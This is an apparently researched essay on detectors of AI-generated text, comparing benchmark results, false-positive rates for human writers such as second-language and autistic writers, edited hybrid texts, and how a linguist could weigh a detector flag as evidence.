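Machine texts are the majority in both benchmarks, so flagging every text as machine-written gives an F1 of 77 or 78 (last row). Classifiers trained on COLING barely beat that score on COLING itself, and did little or no better than it on PAN CLEF. These results suggest a different reading from that of Pudasaini and colleagues, who emphasise the fall from 97 to 77 or lower when classifiers trained on PAN CLEF were tested on COLING, and describe the COLING-trained classifiers as holding up better.

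The random forest, the best COLING classifier, had an F1 of 80 but a false positive rate of 74%. In the researchers' error analysis of 10,000 test texts, it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts as machine-generated and missed only 139 of 6,280 machine texts.

The researchers also tested the classifier on text by three models released after the training data, and it missed 3% of GPT-5.2's texts, 4% of DeepSeek V3.2's and 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Low miss rates aren't impressive in a classifier that flags three-quarters of human writing. The best PAN CLEF classifier, which wrongly flagged 6% of human texts on its own benchmark, missed less than 1% of DeepSeek's and Gemini's texts but 23% of GPT-5.2's. This is better evidence that a signal carries over to some new models and not others, although the test on new models included no human texts.

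Detectors' high scores on PAN CLEF may partly reflect differences other than machine authorship. The benchmark's human texts include a lot of fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and passages by people who were told to disguise their style. A classifier can therefore do well by separating old novels from modern prose.

Pudasaini and colleagues calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The variety of parts of speech contributed most on PAN CLEF, and the number of paragraphs contributed most on COLING. In the COLING test, correctly labelled machine texts typically had one paragraph, while correctly labelled human texts typically had 17. The number of paragraphs depends on how a text is formatted, so adding paragraph breaks could change how the detector labels it.

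*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar clues in COLING data using a different method, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that a person can label. The features that best predicted authorship included code brackets, HTML attributes and words from celebrity news. Such features may separate human from AI text in a dataset without helping to identify whether a person or a model wrote a new essay.

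A measurement error may also explain part of the failure across benchmarks. Pudasaini and colleagues define the variety of parts of speech as an entropy, but they report an average of about 2.3 for PAN CLEF and 12 for COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would need at least 4,096 different labels, and taggers for English use a few dozen. The researchers seem to have calculated the feature differently for the two benchmarks. If the classifiers received these values, those trained on PAN CLEF were given impossible numbers on COLING for the feature they relied on most.

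One result suggests that the features themselves carry over to some extent. On a third collection, Ghostbuster, the best PAN CLEF classifier averaged only 64, but combining all four PAN CLEF classifiers raised the average to 94.6. Combining classifiers can't add information that was missing from all of them, so at least some of the others must have done much better on the new texts. The highest benchmark score was a poor basis for choosing a classifier for new data.

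### Neural detectors without formatting clues

Xia, Stańczak and Roth removed many of these shortcuts in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026). They had seven models write counterparts to 12,000 human-written abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions, using six kinds of prompt. They asked the models to match the lengths of the human texts, and deleted headings, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure!". Then they trained neural detectors, each on one genre, one model and one kind of prompt.

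The detectors were nearly perfect on texts like those they were trained on. Formatting can't explain this, so the language of human and LLM-generated texts must differ. But accuracy could fall almost to the 50% expected from guessing when the genre changed. Detectors trained on abstracts were right as little as 57% of the time on news, though those trained on reviews or answers did better. Changing the prompt usually mattered less, except when the prompt included three human examples, which lowered accuracy to between 80% and 89%.

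Xia and colleagues tried to explain these losses with 80 linguistic features. For each feature, they measured the gap between human and machine text in the training data, subtracted the gap in the test data, and correlated the result with accuracy. When only the model changed, accuracy correlated most strongly with the result for past-tense verbs in one type of detector (0.42) and for the pronoun *it* in the other (0.39). A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. When the genre changed, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

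Their method could easily miss an important feature. Swapping the training and test data reverses the sign of the difference. If a detector does equally badly in both directions, the two results cancel out and the correlation is zero, however much the feature matters. The correlations can therefore help explain why, for example, detection carries over better from reviews to news than from news to reviews, but not why it might be poor in both directions.

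### How much the study designs explain

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their use of different metrics. Pudasaini and colleagues report F1 for machine text on benchmarks where most texts are machine-written, which hides false positives. El Attar and colleagues use macro F1, which also counts the human texts. Converted to macro F1, the COLING random forest's results on those 10,000 texts are about 0.60, the same as the lowest score in the 284-feature study, even though the random forest was tested on familiar data.

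Training data explain some of the rest. The classifiers with 284 features were trained on up to ten genres and 30 models at once, so a feature that worked in only one of them had less influence. Each neural detector in Xia and colleagues' study was trained on a single combination of genre and model, which makes the test cleaner but failure on a new genre more likely. The random forests of Reinhart and colleagues, which did much worse on research abstracts by GPT-3.5, were also trained on text produced with only one way of prompting. A commercial detector with varied training data could do better than any of these. But variety isn't enough by itself, since classifiers trained on COLING, which covers more than eight genres and many models, still flagged most human texts.

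The studies conflict on lexical richness, and differences in study design explain only part of the conflict. In Pudasaini and colleagues' data, the average type-token ratio was higher for machine text than for human text in PAN CLEF (0.59 against 0.56), lower in COLING (0.61 against 0.63) and the same in Ghostbuster (0.49). A detector trained on PAN CLEF to treat a high ratio as a sign of machine text would have the relationship backwards on COLING. Machine texts were shorter on average in all three collections, so length doesn't explain the reversal.

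The strong result for richness in the 284-feature study may therefore depend on its count of words that occur in no other text. Researchers could check this by counting the words missing from a fixed outside corpus, such as a large collection from before 2022, so that the count no longer depends on the test set. Until then, the finding that richness carries over to new models is promising for large collections but unproven for single essays.

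All these tests also use models more or less as their developers released them. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) found that adapting a model to a genre makes its text closer to human writing on almost all linguistic features and harder to detect. A detector's success with standard chatbots is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise text from an adapted model.

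## Human writing mistaken for machine writing

Recognising machine text by its style also requires that few people write as models do. On average, human writing differs enough from model writing for classifiers to work, but some groups of people write more like models than others. Even a low error rate produces many false accusations if most of the texts a detector examines are human.

### From error rates to false accusations

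The random forest that Reinhart and colleagues trained on Biber features identified 95.8% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 9.8% of human ones. Suppose it classifies 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. At those rates, it would flag about 96 of the machine-written essays and 88 of the 900 human ones. Only 52% of the 184 flagged essays would be machine-written, although the classifier would label 91% of all the essays correctly.

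Some commercial detectors do much better. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages, written before 2022 by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and 297 passages that three recent models wrote from short prompts. Originality.ai flagged 19 of the human passages (3.8%) and missed one machine passage. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages, but zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. The table repeats the calculation, using that upper limit for Pangram.

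| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught | Correct flags if 1 text in 10 is machine-written | Correct flags if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 9.8% | 95.8% | 52% | 9% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 99.7% | 74% | 21% |
| Pangram (upper limit) | 0.6% | 100% | 95% | 63% |

A larger test suggests that Pangram's true rate is far below this limit. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the researchers expected no machine text. If it also caught nearly all machine texts, about 99% of its flags would be right even if only one text in 100 were machine-written. The reliability of a flag depends heavily on the detector, however. An open model flagged 1,593 of the same pages, and BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports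 that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a higher risk for some writers. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 passages, and 16 of these were fiction, which means it flagged 10% of the fiction passages. For an editor of short stories, it would therefore be about as unreliable as the random forest.

A detector may also wrongly flag the same person repeatedly. Pudasaini and colleagues cite a false positive rate below 1% per document from Turnitin, whose detector many universities use. If the rate were 1% and errors were random, a student who submitted 30 essays would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag. If errors depend on writing style, most students will never be falsely flagged, but a few may be flagged several times, and each new flag will seem to confirm the earlier ones.

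### Second-language and autistic writers

The best-known evidence that detectors mistake human writing for machine writing concerns second-language (L2) writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

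Those 18 essays had especially low perplexity, meaning a language model could predict their words unusually well. Writers with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which are easy to predict, and many early detectors treated predictable text as machine text. When ChatGPT made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average share flagged as machine-written fell to 12%, and when it simplified the American essays, their average rose to 57%.

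These results support the explanation, but the two groups also differed in age and task. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the 61% is a poor guide to current tools.

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so the gap had shrunk but not closed. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so low perplexity probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

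One study found no consistent bias against second-language (L2) writers in Czech. Their essays were harder for a language model to predict than essays by native-speaking schoolchildren, probably because grammatical errors outweighed the effect of a limited vocabulary. Plagramme flagged 2% of the L2 essays and 1% of the native ones, not a significant difference. A neural detector that the researchers trained flagged 48% of the L2 essays and 28% of the native ones, but the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the native essays.

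The most realistic recent test in English also found no bias. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program. GPTZero labelled almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT as AI-written. The false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who took an English test. However, the study counted only high-confidence verdicts, and these applicants probably wrote better English than many L2 students do.

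The companies' own figures also show little difference between L2 and first-language texts. In a comparison by Pangram, Turnitin wrongly flagged 1.4% of L2 texts and 1.3% of first-language texts, and Pangram flagged almost none of either. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, report no false flags on the 91 TOEFL essays. This is weak evidence because the essays have been public since 2023, and Pangram itself warns that developers can train on published benchmarks. The newer evidence doesn't support the claim that all detectors are biased against L2 writers, but particular detectors can be.

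There is less evidence about autistic writers, some of whom report false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared posts from Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from general forums. After they cut every post to 300 words, a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.7% of posts from the autistic forums and 1.2% of posts from the general ones. The difference is statistically significant but small. The researchers had to infer who was autistic from the forum they posted in, and the results may not apply to current detectors.

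Writers who sound like a model may be penalized even when nobody uses a detector. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to rate essays and judge whether AI had written them. Staff suspected that some essays were AI-written, and GPTZero classified about a third of those as human-written. The suspected essays received lower ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and GPTZero's classification.

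### Why corpus features make different errors

Perplexity-based detectors, which flag predictable text, may mistake writers with a limited vocabulary for machines. Detectors based on corpus features may misjudge different people. In Kendro and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's essays had a richer vocabulary than the human ones, so a detector trained on the study's essays would be more likely to flag people with an unusually wide vocabulary. It would probably treat L2 writers and native speakers alike, because their essays had about equally rich vocabularies.

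Grammar could produce a similar reversal. Simplifying an essay usually removes nominalisations, which makes it less like the dense style of instruction-tuned models, even though its words become easier to predict. Running a detector based on Biber features on L2 writing would test this prediction.

Polishing a person's English can make a false accusation more or less likely, depending on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by L2 writers before and after professional editing by people. For documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which measures predictability, from 25% to 32%. It lowered the rate of MAGE, a classifier trained on labelled examples, from 17% to 8%.

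False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the 13 open detectors. These extremes arose partly because Park and colleagues rescaled all the scores and applied the same cutoff to every detector. The study had no first-language writers for comparison, so it can't show whether the detectors were biased against second-language writers.

### Formal and formulaic prose

Grammatical features are especially likely to produce false positives in formal registers, where people also write dense, noun-heavy prose. If human research articles averaged 35 nominalisations per 1,000 words and varied as much as the essays in the earlier invented example, that example's cutoff of 23 would wrongly flag 93% of them.

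A classifier based on word counts, which Al Ali and colleagues trained on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction, wrongly flagged 1% of new human texts of the same kinds as machine-written, but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. The detector Plagramme flagged 4% of a sample of the same abstracts, so a detector can make far fewer errors on formal writing. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study in which literature reviews were particularly prone to false positives, presumably because they are formal and formulaic.

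The best commercial detectors seem to rarely mistake human writing for machine writing. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram flagged 0.02% of about 63,000 human academic texts in English, though they still warn of false positives on lists, instructions and templated writing. In Epoch AI's test of three detectors, two flagged none of the 165 scientific passages written by people, and the third flagged one.

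When a model imitated a scientist's style after seeing five passages of their writing, though, the detectors missed 24–29% of its output, compared with 1–5% for fiction. Where human and machine styles overlap, avoiding false accusations usually means missing more machine text.

### When people pick up the models' words

Most of the low false positive rates above come from texts written before ChatGPT. If people now write more like models, the rates for new human writing could be higher.

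Suppose a marker word appears in 0.5% of human abstracts and 10% of machine-written ones, and one abstract in ten is machine-written. An abstract containing the word then has a 69% chance of being machine-written. If people began using the word more, so that it appeared in 2% of human abstracts, the chance would fall to 36%.

Published writing provides little evidence that people have adopted words from chatbots, because a word becomes more common whether authors have learned it or a chatbot has inserted it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that online writing varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release, and that higher LLM use predicted a further decline in this variation. This suggests that LLM-written or LLM-edited text caused much of the change, but it doesn't show whether people's unaided writing changed too.

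Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed detector scores less in documents from 2023 onwards than in earlier ones. They suggest that writing increasingly resembles the text used to train detectors. Alternatively, the documents' writers may have had a chatbot polish their drafts before sending them to the editors.

The signs of adoption that Yakura and colleagues found in speech are better evidence, because nobody can paste text into a spontaneous conversation. But people giving talks may read from a script that a chatbot helped to write. If a word used to appear in 0.5% of talks and appears in 10% of LLM-written scripts, then using such scripts for 3% of talks would raise its share to about 0.8%, an increase of more than half, even if no speaker had adopted the word.

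The most convincing test would follow the same people in unscripted conversation, or in writing that researchers watched them produce, before and after they began using chatbots. People have plausibly picked up some individual words from chatbots. That would make word lists less reliable, but it would have less effect on a detector that combines many features, unless people also adopted the models' grammar.

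### Human drafts that a model edits

The usual definition of a false positive assumes that either a person or a machine wrote the text. Queralt, Esparcia and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Human, or Hybrid?*, tested three commercial detectors on texts that don't fit this assumption. Their Spanish corpus, CorpIdentIA, has 180 letters from a tenant to a landlord who refuses to return a 3,000-euro deposit.

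People wrote 30 of the letters for a study in 2015, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok wrote another 30. The models also edited the 30 human letters, using the prompt "Improve the text and explain what you have improved". The remaining 90 were machine letters in which people had added sentences, inserted grammatical errors or changed the punctuation. The table shows how often each detector reported any AI involvement.

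| Letters | Number | Originality.ai | GPTZero | Copyleaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 | 10% | 3% | 23% |
| Machine | 30 | 100% | 87% | 77% |
| Machine, altered by people | 90 | 100% | 99% | 80% |
| Human, edited by Gemini | 10 | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Human, edited by ChatGPT or Grok | 20 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Small human edits did little to hide machine text. The human letters edited by a model were harder to classify, and the results depended on how much the model had changed. Given the same request, Gemini kept more of the original wording, while ChatGPT and Grok rewrote most letters almost completely.

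None of the detectors could reliably identify mixed authorship. Originality.ai has no label for it. GPTZero labelled 19 of the 90 altered machine letters as mixed, but described 18 of those as human texts that AI had edited, which is the wrong way round. The false positive rates are uncertain because there were only 30 human letters. Originality.ai's three errors, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 27%.

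Flagging a person's letter that an LLM has rewritten is correct if the rule forbids machine wording, but it may mislead if the question is who decided what to say. Jaques found that LLMs often change more than they are asked to, so a student who asked only for corrections could submit an essay with many features of machine text.

A finished text may not show who did the intellectual work. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers who submit identical wording. One accepted a model's argument without checking it, while the other developed the same argument through a long and critical exchange with the model. A detector would have to give both texts the same label. In a few informal trials, Las Vergnas also found that Pangram could classify unchanged sentences differently when other parts of the text changed, so a highlight is weak evidence about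 the sentence itself.

### What a linguist could say about one disputed text

A linguist can responsibly say how well the text fits each of two explanations, but not who wrote it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed features if a particular model wrote the text divided by their probability if the person wrote it. For a flag from the random forest, the ratio is 95.8/9.8, or about 10.

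Multiplying the odds based on other evidence by the ratio gives the odds after a flag. If one essay in ten is machine-written, the odds rise from 1 to 9 before the test to about 10 to 9 after a flag, which is the same 52% as before. If saved drafts had reduced the odds to 1 to 99, a flag would raise them to only about 1 to 10. The linguist can report the ratio, but whoever decides the case has to judge the drafts and other evidence.

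The ratio's reliability depends on the texts used to calculate it. The human comparison texts should match the disputed one in register, length and the writer's proficiency, and the machine texts should come from models the writer could have used, with realistic prompts. Detectors often perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, so error rates from a public benchmark are a poor substitute for rates measured on matching texts. The writer's earlier work is also a useful comparison, although a change in style could come from editing, practice or a different kind of assignment.

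Some texts are too short to support any conclusion. The University of Chicago Booth School of Business reports that GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram were all less accurate on passages under 50 words.

Agreement between detectors can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The seven detectors in the TOEFL study unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have unanimously flagged about three. Their errors were related, so a second or third flag added less evidence than an independent one would have. A detector that works differently can be a better check. Pangram 4, for example, cleared all 1,593 web pages that the open model had wrongly flagged.

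A detector's stated confidence is not the probability that an accusation is correct, and Queralt and colleagues found that some errors came with high confidence. A defensible conclusion would be more limited, for example: "These grammatical features are about five times as likely in essays by this model as in the student's earlier work. They could also appear if the student wrote a draft and asked the model to revise it." According to Las Vergnas, Turnitin warns against using its AI report as the sole basis for action against a student. Drafts, version histories and a conversation about the essay can provide evidence about how the student wrote it, which the finished text often can't.
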